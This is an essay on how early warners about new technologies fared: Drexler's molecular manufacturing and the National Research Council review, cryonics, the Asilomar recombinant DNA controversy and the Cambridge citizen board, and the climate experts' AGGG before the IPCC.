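The National Research Council's tasks under the Act of 2003 included a feasibility study limited to molecular self-assembly. Its committee concluded that self-assembly is feasible for simple materials and devices, but probably not for complicated ones, because the process can't correct mistakes. If each part of an object has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, an object with a million parts comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten million parts almost never does.

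The committee then went beyond its instructions and considered the question Congress had dropped, whether manufacturing systems could build complex objects with molecular precision. It heard a presentation from the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a nonprofit that promotes Drexler's approach. But the committee's discussion of the question takes up only four pages, according to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

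The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, or the range of reactions they could perform. The committee accepted that the technical arguments used established science, but it knew of no experiments that would support a prediction. It placed the work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering, perhaps in the tradition of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published a paper on exploring space by rocket in 1903, decades before anyone did so. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

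The American committee's review neither ruled out molecular manufacturing nor endorsed it. The Foresight Institute fairly describes the review as a call for experiments toward the technology. The institute also maintains that nobody has suggested a flaw in Drexler's analysis, but Smalley suggested several, and the dispute is about whether they are fatal. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive than the committee, reporting that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. In 2015 GiveWell knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation, though most of the people it interviewed, who included Drexler, found some form of the technology plausible in principle.

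### What researchers have built since

On the day the letters appeared, Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that molecular assembly would be providing tools to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. As of 2026, no one has built an assembler or a desktop nanofactory.

The most direct attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began in the early 2000s. They hoped to place carbon atoms on diamond, then assemble complex structures, then run the process in parallel, all by 2023. Nearly all of their work was theoretical. One simulation showed a problem much like Smalley's sticky fingers. The simulated tool carried a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, where the pair bonded readily, but the tool tended to pull the pair off again as it withdrew. A tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and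 one tipped with silicon failed every time. In a later and more elaborate simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. Smalley had identified a real difficulty, but its severity seems to depend on the tool and on how well the model represents the tool.

The collaboration had one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. The project started in 2008. After ten months on diamond, the team had only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. Moriarty switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and his group operated a tiny mechanical switch on its surface.

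| What researchers have done | What it lacks as a step to a nanofactory |
|---|---|
| Slid atoms into patterns on a surface with a microscope tip, from 1990 | The patterns are flat |
| Built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and sets it down elsewhere | Changes in acidity drive it, and it moves a single cargo |
| Folded DNA into boxes, and into a device that targeted tumours in mice | The parts are soft and do not manufacture anything |

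The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the designers of molecular machines, so the general idea of machinery at this scale is now respectable. But in 2023 Moriarty said nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

Drexler told GiveWell that disagreement about feasibility was holding back progress, while Jones said progress was slow mainly because the science is hard. The lack of results would count more heavily against Drexler if more people had tried. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had revenue of $2,194 in 2013, while the federal budget for 2015 provided more than $1.5 billion for the NNI and included no programme focused on his proposal. But IEEE Spectrum observed that Moriarty had found money for his experiments while leading proponents kept publishing theoretical calculations. His work on diamond was stopped by problems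 with the surface, not by a funding agency.

### Refusing the money and refusing the study

A funding agency can turn down an idea without proof that it is false. Budgets are limited, and Smalley's question about which reactions would work was reason enough to prefer other proposals. But a feasibility study is meant to find out whether the idea is false. Refusing the study on the grounds that the idea is false would require someone to have already shown that it was, and in 2003 nobody had.

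One sensible objection is that officials can't investigate every danger somebody imagines, so they need some threshold. In *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, Schummer and Baird (2004) introduced a paper by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who addressed this problem by proposing a way to assess arguments that rest on the mere possibility of harm.

Drexler's claim would have met a reasonable threshold for study. It did not contradict known physics, as a perpetual motion machine does, and he had published calculations that other scientists could check. Congress was also ordering a study of safeguards against self-replicating machines, and it is hard to choose safeguards without some idea of whether the machines could exist. The NanoBusiness Alliance turned out to be right that molecular manufacturing would have no market within fifteen years. That was a good argument about where to put research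 money, but a poor one against a study that would have estimated when the technology might arrive.

### Cryonics and the cost of bad relations

Muehlhauser looked at molecular nanotechnology alongside cryonics because both had grown so slowly. By the mid-2010s, half a century after cryonics began, companies had preserved only about 250 people. He noticed that advocates in both fields had gone to the general public before doing much technical work, and had won a good deal of press coverage. This annoyed scientists in neighbouring fields, who thought that ideas without evidence were getting more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly assumed that the publicity had brought in large grants. The advocates made matters worse by speaking dismissively of cryobiology and chemistry, the fields from which they most needed recruits and money. The scientists responded with boundary work,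 drawing a line between their own science and what the advocates were doing.

Nanotechnology fits this account only roughly. Drexler's first paper appeared in a scientific journal five years before his popular book, but his detailed analysis came six years after the book. Between the two, the public heard mostly from one side. The *Whole Earth Review* published a debate, Garfinkel and Drexler (1990), and noted in its introduction that critiques of the science had been "nonexistent in the public discourse". Bensaude-Vincent confirms that many scientists deplored the publicity. But popular writing also won people over, including Smalley.

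The retaliation against cryonics was severe, if the account that Muehlhauser relies on is accurate. It comes from Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, who had every reason to make his opponents look bad. Besides changing the bylaws of their society to keep cryonicists out, cryobiologists are supposed to have done the following:

- They repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue.
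- They passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion within professional societies, or asked them to resign.
- They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so that cryonicists had to build their own.
- They wrote to the California board that oversees funeral directors and embalmers, urging it to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

If Darwin's account is even half true, the cryobiologists were trying to put a rival out of business as well as correct its science, since boycotting a supplier doesn't show that cryonics fails.

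Cryonicists, however, fared at least as badly as Drexler without warning of any danger. They had made an implausible promise and irritated the relevant experts. This suggests that outsiders who make bold claims can expect such treatment whether or not they raise an alarm, which weakens the case that Drexler's warning kept him out.

Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether bad relations made much difference to either field. Doubts about feasibility might fully explain their slow growth. His two cases can't separate these causes, because both fields combined unproven claims with bad relations. The order is uncertain too, since people often become rude after being dismissed. Smalley had publicly criticized assemblers for at least six years before Drexler accused him, in 2003, of attacking a straw man.

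### Whether politer advocates would have done better

Moriarty's path into the Nanofactory Collaboration comes closest to a test. He began as a critic, setting out detailed objections in a 2004 debate with an advocate and calling even the most basic reaction that the theorists had proposed "practically near-impossible". His later correspondence with Freitas led him to join the project. Patient technical argument had brought molecular manufacturing a sceptical experimentalist with his own laboratory, which the quarrel with Smalley never did, but diamond remained just as difficult to work with.

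Scientific standing mattered as well as manners. Like Drexler, Smalley thought controlling matter down to a few atoms would have an immense effect on everything from computing to medicine. MIT Technology Review assured readers that Smalley's expectations for nanotechnology were "no ravings from the latest trendy 'futurist'", and pointed to his Nobel Prize and his new $33 million centre. Even if Drexler had been more courteous, he would have lacked the credentials that made such a promise respectable, and his warnings would still have worried people who depended on public support. Courtesy might have brought him an official review sooner, and perhaps one longer than four pages, but he would still have needed a successful experiment to get a research programme.

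## Founders who kept control and shut out other critics, as in recombinant DNA

Drexler had no laboratory when he warned about replicators, but the biologists who first warned about recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) ran well-funded laboratories and were about to do the experiments themselves. In 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to pause part of the work and asked the US government to set up a committee. The committee first adopted rules they had written. Some critics lost out, many of them also biologists. Unlike the founders, these critics wanted to discuss who would bear the risk, who would profit, and whether anyone should do the work at all.

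### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to study how genes work in mammals. Researchers had isolated SV40 in 1960 and soon linked it to tumours in hamsters. They found it in some batches of polio vaccine, which manufacturers had grown in monkey kidney cells, and a survey in 1961 and 1962 showed that many vaccinated people had antibodies to it. Fredrickson (1991) tells this history in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for its rules on recombinant DNA research, so he had a stake in how people judged them.

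Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, planned to copy the virus's genes in *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. She would join SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome, and put the combined ring into a bacterium. As the bacterium divided, its descendants would carry the virus's genes, giving Mertz as much of the DNA as she needed. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so a modified bacterium that escaped might multiply in somebody's intestine and spread to other people, taking the tumour-virus genes along. Nobody knew whether it could survive outside the laboratory, or whether SV40 caused cancer in people.

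In June 1971 Mertz described the plan during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. In the Science History Institute podcast *Science, Interrupted* (Distillations, 2025), Mertz recalls Berg asking, "who is this kook?" Berg then consulted colleagues and friends, could not convince himself that the experiment carried no risk, and had dropped it by the end of the year. He also asked Pollack to help him organize a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses.

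About 100 scientists met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with no journalists invited. They found no evidence that the viruses they worked with caused cancer in people, and some were already worrying about the cost of precautions. Francis Black of Yale said that if five or ten people lost their lives, it might be a small price for controlling cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the experiments and would get none of the fame. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg had his own laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them tested positive, which meant they had already been exposed to the virus, although nobody reported an illness.

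### From two letters to a federal committee

The method soon became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which will join to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a small research meeting that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and had put the result into *E. coli*. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the possible dangers. The participants who were still there the next morning voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, which *Science* published in September, they asked for a committee to study the problem. Singer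 suggested Berg to lead it.

Berg chose six colleagues, who met with him for one day in April 1974. Eleven scientists signed the letter that came out of the meeting, which appeared that July and made four requests:

- Scientists everywhere should put off two kinds of experiment, those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that linked the DNA of tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.
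- They should think carefully before linking any animal DNA to bacterial DNA.
- The director of the NIH should set up an advisory committee to assess the hazards, find ways to stop the new molecules spreading, and write guidelines.
- Scientists from around the world should meet early in 1975.

Berg had already lost a lead by holding back. While his laboratory refrained from cloning SV40, Cohen and Boyer went ahead with plasmids. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, joined them in cloning frog genes without telling Berg. Yi reports that Berg was quite upset because his group lost its claim to have been first. Giving up such a lead is hard to explain if the founders merely wanted to protect their own research.

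They did bargain over who signed. In a version that Fredrickson takes from the journalist John Lear, Cohen asked to join the committee and Berg turned him down. Cohen then feared for his plasmid research and threatened to publish a rival letter, and Berg invited him to sign.

The NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) on 7 October 1974, less than three months after the letter. The committee's official tasks matched the letter's third request almost word for word. Drexler, by contrast, spent years asking for one feasibility study and did not get it.

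### Who came to Asilomar

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg took suggestions but chose the final list himself. He invited some 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, all "among molecular biology's elite", in Fredrickson's words. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. A few lawyers also spoke.

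Technical knowledge was not strictly necessary to join the organizing committee. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that when the immunologist Niels Jerne hesitated because he didn't know the field well enough, Berg told him that wisdom and good judgement mattered more. Jerne had just told a magazine that his own planned experiment would be "entirely harmless". Cobb adds that Jerne never took part, pleading illness, though a colleague remembered him thinking that the whole thing was wrong.

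Specialists in epidemics were scarce. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal infection in Britain, asked one panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted sheepishly that they probably had too little experience.

The people who had spoken up earliest are also missing from the list of participants. They include Pollack, who had told *Science* in 1973 that the field was in a "pre-Hiroshima condition", and the two researchers who had approached Singer and Söll. Mertz is missing too, but she had decided to have nothing more to do with recombinant DNA because she thought society should judge whether a discovery was for its benefit. There is no sign that Berg refused to invite any of them. Still, by the time the alarm led to an institution, it had passed from junior scientists to senior ones, who shaped that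 institution.

### What the organizers kept off the agenda

David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT and one of the organizers, opened the conference by setting aside two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and biological weapons. The first raised ethical and political questions that might obscure the technical ones. On the second, Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that.

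The working group on plasmids had come with a statement asking for an international treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. The organizers left it out of their draft. Asked why, Baltimore said that the participants disagreed about whether this was a practical matter or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg found a compromise that advised against some experiments with the containment then available but did not mention weapons. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped to persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, was not at the meeting. The Soviet Union had already started a secret weapons programme that used recombinant DNA. In 1980, governments agreed that the existing treaty on biological weapons covered the technique, which gave the working group much of what it had wanted.

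The organizers also left out a third subject, money, without announcing that they had. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter asking others to hold back, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. Berg knew about the application, and Yi cites Cobb's view that he feared news of it would derail the discussion of safety. At Asilomar, Robert Helling, one of Cohen's co-authors, asked him about the application, and Cohen refused to discuss it. Most of the participants voted on the rules without knowing that Stanford had applied for the patent. Cohen had told Stanford's lawyer that he would not gain personally from it, but Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976.

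Yi lists several scholars who have criticized the conference for reducing a social question to one of technical risk, among them Hurlbut, Botelho and Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote one of the main histories of the controversy. In their defence, the organizers had three and a half days, four groups of specialists who barely shared a vocabulary, and nobody else to turn to if they failed to agree. Krimsky suggested bringing in environmental organizations and experts on infectious disease and occupational health, but Fredrickson points out that Krimsky also saw a risk of losing control of the issues.

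That defence works better for human genetic engineering, which was still far off, than for the patent, which already involved people in the room. It also leaves out another motive, the wish to avoid outside control. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how injured workers might sue and suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with the final say over the rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks", which Gieryn would recognize as boundary work to protect their autonomy.

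On the last morning Berg called for a show of hands on the organizers' statement, which allowed most of the research to resume under safeguards matched to the risk. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who both opposed strict rules, and Cohen, who objected to voting on wording he had not seen. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret supporting the pause and campaigned against any law on the subject. So the founders were not united, and the best-known dissenters in the room wanted fewer restrictions.

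### A committee of users writes the guidelines

The RAC first met the day after Asilomar ended and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Ten of its twelve members had been at Asilomar, but only one, the Stanford biochemist David Hogness, had signed the 1974 letter. None of the conference's five organizers had a seat. Berg's group therefore had much more control over the committee's agenda than over its membership. It had defined the committee's job, called for the conference that most of the members attended, and written the text they began with.

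The committee included people with differing views on risk. One was Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had answered the 1974 letter with a sixteen-page memorandum asking for some tighter restrictions. Another was Waclaw Szybalski, who had voted against the Asilomar statement. But nearly all the members came from the same kind of laboratory. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, complained that most members were already using recombinant DNA or planned to, and that some of the committee's advisers had commercial interests in it. Their article appeared in the magazine of a group that opposed the committee, but the membership list supports their claim about the members.

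In May 1975 the committee gave the job of drafting permanent guidelines to Hogness, Szybalski and two others. Hogness had been joining fruit-fly DNA to plasmids, so he was helping to write rules for his own experiments. The full committee turned their text into a proposal at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July.

At a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor in August, biologists attacked the proposal as a retreat from earlier, stricter positions. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, names Harrison Echols, Richard Goldstein, David Botstein and Mark Pearson as the leaders of a petition calling it too weak. Most letters to the committee also called the proposal too lax. The committee appointed a new drafting group under Elizabeth Kutter, a biologist at Evergreen State College, and left Hogness out. In December the members met in La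 Jolla, California, with all three versions printed side by side, and voted on them item by item.

The NIH issued the final guidelines in June 1976. They set a level of physical containment for experiments according to risk, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one for the most dangerous organisms. They also required weakened strains of bacteria for some of the work, so that any that escaped would be unlikely to survive.

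The petitioners succeeded because they were the committee's peers and argued about containment, which the committee had already agreed to discuss. Botstein had been at Asilomar. Other biologists with equally good credentials had tried to raise different questions six months earlier, but the conference had not discussed them.

### The critics with wider concerns

Science for the People was a group of left-wing scientists that grew out of the protests against the Vietnam War. Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, one of its leading members, was the first to isolate a single gene, in 1969. He and his colleague James Shapiro then called a press conference to warn that governments might misuse such work, which they described as "far more frightening than hopeful". Beckwith was therefore an early alarmist too, and his warning came two years before Pollack's telephone call and was public from the start.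 This case is thus less of an exception to the simple pattern than it first appears.

On the third day at Asilomar, participants received an open letter from nine members of the group, all at Harvard, MIT or Boston University. It denied that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone" and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss it. Sydney Brenner, one of the organizers, regretted the group's absence and said later that most people had read the letter and thrown it away.

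Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT who signed it, cared most about the people who worked in laboratories. In Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), he recalls the women who washed glassware one floor below the scientists. They faced the same microbes without the scientists' training, and no one had asked them about the rules. King also expected recombinant DNA to become a manufacturing industry, with waste and pollution like any other. "In our labs, people get sick," he told a public hearing in 1976, and he admitted his own laboratory poured salmonella down the drain.

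That spring the group's members at MIT surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that they found a lack of clean places to eat, too little training, no occupational health service and no system for enforcing safety rules. As campaigners, they may have exaggerated the problems, but Berg's blood tests had already shown how easily a virus could reach everyone in a good laboratory.

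King also questioned who should decide. He said the choice of pipette was a scientific question, but whether to go ahead was a social one, because "the people here pay the taxes, and they bear the risk". He compared the NIH guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. The comparison is unfair to researchers who had suspended their own experiments, but it would have seemed fairer to anyone who knew about Stanford's patent application.

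Two eminent biologists questioned whether the work should be done at all. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped Watson and Crick work out the structure of DNA, wrote to *Science* in 1976 that people could stop splitting the atom or visiting the moon, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". Leaks of chemicals or radiation get weaker with time, whereas an escaped organism can multiply. Chargaff doubted that anyone had the right to take such an irreversible step to satisfy the ambition and curiosity of a few scientists.

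Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, argued that evolution had kept the genes of bacteria largely separate from those of plants and animals, and that scientists were about to remove that barrier without knowing what it was for. He later asked whether there was some knowledge that scientists should not seek.

Sinsheimer had asked whether bacteria and animals often exchange genes. A supporter of the research could reply that viruses had always moved genes between cells, but that would not settle his question. A supporter could also object that a rule against every irreversible step would forbid a great deal else. The disagreement was partly about the burden of proof. Berg's side wanted evidence of harm before giving up the research, while Chargaff wanted evidence of safety before anyone began.

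Berg invited Sinsheimer to Asilomar, and in 1976 Sinsheimer sat on the committee that advised the director of the NIH. But the RAC never had to answer his broader question.

### Cambridge lets the public decide

Outsiders first gained real power through a city council. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard biologists objected, and a local newspaper put the story on its front page. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years over land and parking, called public hearings.

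Singer came before the council to defend the NIH guidelines. She had urged caution for three years, and she told the councillors she was surprised that people now counted her among the unconcerned. Councillor David Clem asked her whether civilians should control the military. He meant that people with an interest in an activity shouldn't also regulate it.

Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work. The council chose a shorter moratorium, of three months according to Scheffler and six according to Park and Thacher, and appointed a board of residents to study the risk. The city chose people who had no personal or professional stake in the research. They included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, an engineer, a homemaker and Krimsky, who taught at nearby Tufts University and sympathized with Science for the People. The board heard about 75 hours of testimony over more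 than four months.

In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead, with requirements that went beyond the federal ones. It also asked for checks on the health of laboratory workers and on whether modified organisms were escaping. The council's ordinance banned P4 experiments and set up a city committee to supervise the universities' biohazard committees. The city's rules applied to everyone, including private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not bind. David Baltimore complained to MIT that the city now forbade research that the NIH allowed.

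Berg and his colleagues had feared that laypeople would panic or fail to follow the science, but the board did neither. Science for the People had hoped that ordinary citizens would ask who stood to gain from genetic engineering, but the board called the philosophical issues "beyond the scope of our charge" and kept to public health, much as the scientists at Asilomar had. Park and Thacher attributed this narrow focus to the lack of a popular movement behind the board. The biologist George Wald gave the simpler explanation that people kept returning to safety because it was "a smaller and more handleable subject".

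The local rules lasted. When the biotechnology company Biogen came to Cambridge in 1980, it negotiated with the city to revive them, because it wanted to be sure that nobody would close its laboratory later. Vellucci cut the ribbon at a Biogen plant and said he liked recombinant DNA experiments when they paid taxes. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules.

### Non-scientists on the RAC

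The founders did better in Washington, where members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and none passed. Scientists, including some who had organized Asilomar, lobbied hard against the bills. The RAC remained the main national authority. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy was self-governance by scientists more than its particular rules.

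The NIH did widen the membership of its recombinant DNA committee. In 1976 it added Emmette Redford, a professor of government, and LeRoy Walters, who directed the Center for Bioethics at the Kennedy Institute. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, went further in 1978, ordering the NIH to appoint several more non-scientists. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and other scientists protested because they feared that laypeople would not understand the issues. The work of the Cambridge citizen board, already finished by then, was good evidence against that fear.

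The new members changed the committee's makeup more than its decisions. One of them was Krimsky, a critic of Asilomar who could now vote on the rules, and Ray Thornton, a former congressman, later became chairman. But the NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978, just as the newcomers arrived, and they did not stop it. The committee also did not start judging whether particular research was worth doing. By then scientists had considerable reassuring evidence about the bacteria, which may have convinced some of the new members.

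### Whether this was co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick popularized the idea of co-optation in 1949, in a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. He described how a threatened organization protects itself by bringing outsiders into its leadership. Sometimes it gives real power to outsiders strong enough to demand it. In other cases it gives them a visible place but keeps the power for itself, which is closer to what Gamson meant by co-optation.

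Berg's treatment of Cohen resembles the first kind, if Lear's account is right. Cohen could have damaged the 1974 letter, and he became one of its signers.

King was afraid of the second kind. Cobb quotes him explaining later why nobody from Science for the People had gone to Asilomar: he called sending a lone left-winger to such a large meeting "a set-up". His concern was reasonable, since a single critic among 150 people could not have changed the agenda but would have made the meeting look more open. But by staying away, the group gave up its chance to object before the vote.

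Califano's appointments look more like co-optation, because the RAC gained members of the public and went on relaxing its rules. But co-optation also requires the critics' support, and Krimsky did not give his. His 1982 history, published after he had spent several years on the committee, severely criticized how Asilomar had chosen its participants and handled dissent. The label hardly fits Cambridge, where the residents wrote the recommendations and the city made them law. King later advised a drug company on production problems and came to praise the vaccines the technology made possible, but he says he remained the black sheep of his department for fifty years.

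### The four questions, for the founders and for their critics

| | Berg's group | Science for the People |
|---|---|---|
| Did they seek a role? | Yes, Berg led both the study committee and the conference | They sought influence, but some distrusted a seat |
| Did an identifiable actor refuse it? | No | In part |
| Did comparable people who had raised no alarm fare better? | No, most molecular biologists took no part | Yes, if they kept to technical safety |
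| Did the institution take up their concern? | Yes, almost word for word | Laboratory safety in part, the wider questions hardly at all |

The evidence of a refusal is mixed. Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, comes closest to a documented case. When one of the conference's working-group chairmen asked him about the risks of mixing bacterial and animal genes, Signer proposed to talk about eugenics and about who controls research, and he was not invited. But two histories of the controversy say Berg invited Beckwith, who stayed away, so Berg evidently did not exclude people just for belonging to the group.

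The comparison with other scientists is unusually informative because so many of those involved had similar jobs and training. Curtiss asked for stricter containment and got a seat on the RAC. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, wrote a one-person minority report at Asilomar asking his panel to wait for safer methods, and the panel moved towards his position within a day. Botstein helped to lead a petition against the official draft and won a new draft. Signer and King had comparable scientific credentials, but they wanted to talk about power and money, and they had to take their case to a city council. In this field, scientists could warn about a danger without losing influence, but they often lost it when they asked who should be allowed to decide about the danger.

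## Replaced because governments wanted their own body, as in climate science

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research needed one American agency, which already funded such work, to adopt their rules. Scientists who warned about climate change in the 1980s needed a change that only governments could agree to. Most of the carbon dioxide that people add to the atmosphere comes from coal, oil and gas, so a serious response meant changing how whole economies get their energy.

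Governments are unlikely to accept such costs on the word of experts they did not choose and whose work they could not question. If so, a small group of alarmed experts can start an international debate, but governments will replace the group once they have to make commitments, however good its science is. This may be what happened to the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG), a panel of six experts that began work in 1986. Within about two years, governments had their own body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The fullest account is Agrawala's *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997). Agrawala had worked as an analyst for the IPCC and interviewed several of the people involved.

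### Villach, 1985

Scientists had warned about warming long before anyone proposed a treaty. In 1963, participants at a meeting sponsored by the Conservation Foundation, an American environmental organization, estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by 3.8°C. But those at the first World Climate Conference, in 1979, asked only for more research, and experts who met at Villach, Austria, in 1980 thought it too early for a plan to manage emissions.

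In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met at Villach. Two UN bodies, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), hosted the meeting with the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), which is independent of governments. The scientists attended in a personal capacity, and the organizers asked them to "shed their national policy perspectives". They concluded that global temperature would probably rise more in the first half of the 21st century than ever before in human history. They urged scientists and policymakers to begin exploring responses together, and asked the three hosts to set up a small task force that could, if necessary, begin work towards a global treaty.

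Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared these conclusions with earlier assessments and found that the advice was new but little of the science was. The conference expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, the same range that an American report had given in 1979. Franz attributes the new advice partly to other greenhouse gases, such as methane, which could bring the equivalent of a doubling as early as 2030, within the lifetimes of many participants. Governments had also just signed a convention on the ozone layer, so a climate treaty no longer looked hopeless. Thomas Malone, an American scientist who had recommended "caution not panic" to Congress in 1984, told the conference that he had changed his mind and that it was time to start drafting a treaty.

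Franz also thinks the scientists could speak so freely because none of them represented a government. Officials in Washington soon used this against them.

### Six experts without a budget

The three hosts set up the AGGG in July 1986, and each nominated two members. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist, had directed the scientific assessment that the Villach conference relied on. Gordon Goodman ran the Beijer Institute, an environmental research centre in Stockholm. The others were the Canadian climatologist Kenneth Hare, the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe, the Soviet physicist Georgy Golitsyn and the Egyptian ecologist Mohamed Kassas.

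Agrawala thinks the sponsors acted too hastily. They gave the group no money and no clear list of subjects. It did not have to report to the sponsors' governing bodies or to national governments, so the officials who would have to carry out any climate policy had little idea what it was doing. One observer compared the six members to private consultants for the heads of the three organizations. Bolin recalled being "very ambivalent" about the group because it had "no money and no muscle".

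Goodman instead got money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a private American foundation, for two linked workshops in the autumn of 1987, the first at Villach and the second at Bellagio in Italy. He organized them with Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and George Woodwell of the Woods Hole Research Center. The workshops took place under the AGGG's name, although several of its members were too busy to have much influence on them.

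### From a rate of warming to a cut in emissions

The workshop participants tried to turn the science into a limit that governments could use. They proposed that the world should warm by no more than 0.1°C per decade, based largely on ecologists' estimates of how fast certain tree species could spread into new areas as the climate shifted. They calculated that staying within this limit could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66 per cent. They also proposed a maximum rate of sea-level rise of between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade.

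Agrawala objects that no single threshold could apply to every natural and social system, and that scientists are not qualified to decide how much change a society should tolerate. The second objection is stronger. An ecologist can estimate which forests would die at a given rate of warming, but that estimate doesn't settle whether to give up coal to save them. The participants had an answer to the first objection. They meant the limit as a yardstick for policy, and they argued that if governments waited until the uncertainty was acceptably small, most responses would come too late.

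In June 1988 the Canadian government hosted a much larger conference in Toronto. WMO's *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988), the conference proceedings, counts 341 delegates from 46 countries, 204 of them from North America. Only 73 were physical scientists, while 118 were senior officials or advisers on law and policy and 50 were environmental activists. The United States was in a heat wave, and the climate modeller James Hansen had just testified to the Senate about global warming. So many journalists came that the organizers had to add press rooms.

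The conference called for carbon dioxide emissions to be cut by about 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005. Franz heard several explanations of the figure. Some participants said that environmental groups had pushed it through. Others credited an energy working group, which estimated that greater efficiency could cut emissions by 10 per cent and cleaner energy by another 10. The figure may also have been a compromise between the scientists' figure and some countries' wish to do almost nothing. The target was less than a third of the largest cut discussed at Bellagio.

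### What Washington wanted

The decision that ended the AGGG's influence began with a letter from Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who directed UNEP. Tolba had led the negotiations on the ozone convention and wanted a climate treaty next. Writing after the 1985 conference, he urged the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to have the United States act. Federal agencies met in 1986 to discuss a reply but could not agree.

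Hecht and Tirpak describe the dispute in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*. Most of the agencies opposed treaty negotiations, and senior officials thought the evidence too incomplete to justify expensive policies. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but suggested that governments first assess the science together. Hecht and Tirpak were both EPA officials, and their account presents the agency favorably.

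Agrawala suspects that the Department of Energy had another motive. The department had been preparing its own climate assessment, which competed with the international one for the same scientists, and its officials had tried to promote their assessment at Villach with little success. If he is right, the objection was partly boundary work that used government employment instead of scientific credentials to decide who could speak.

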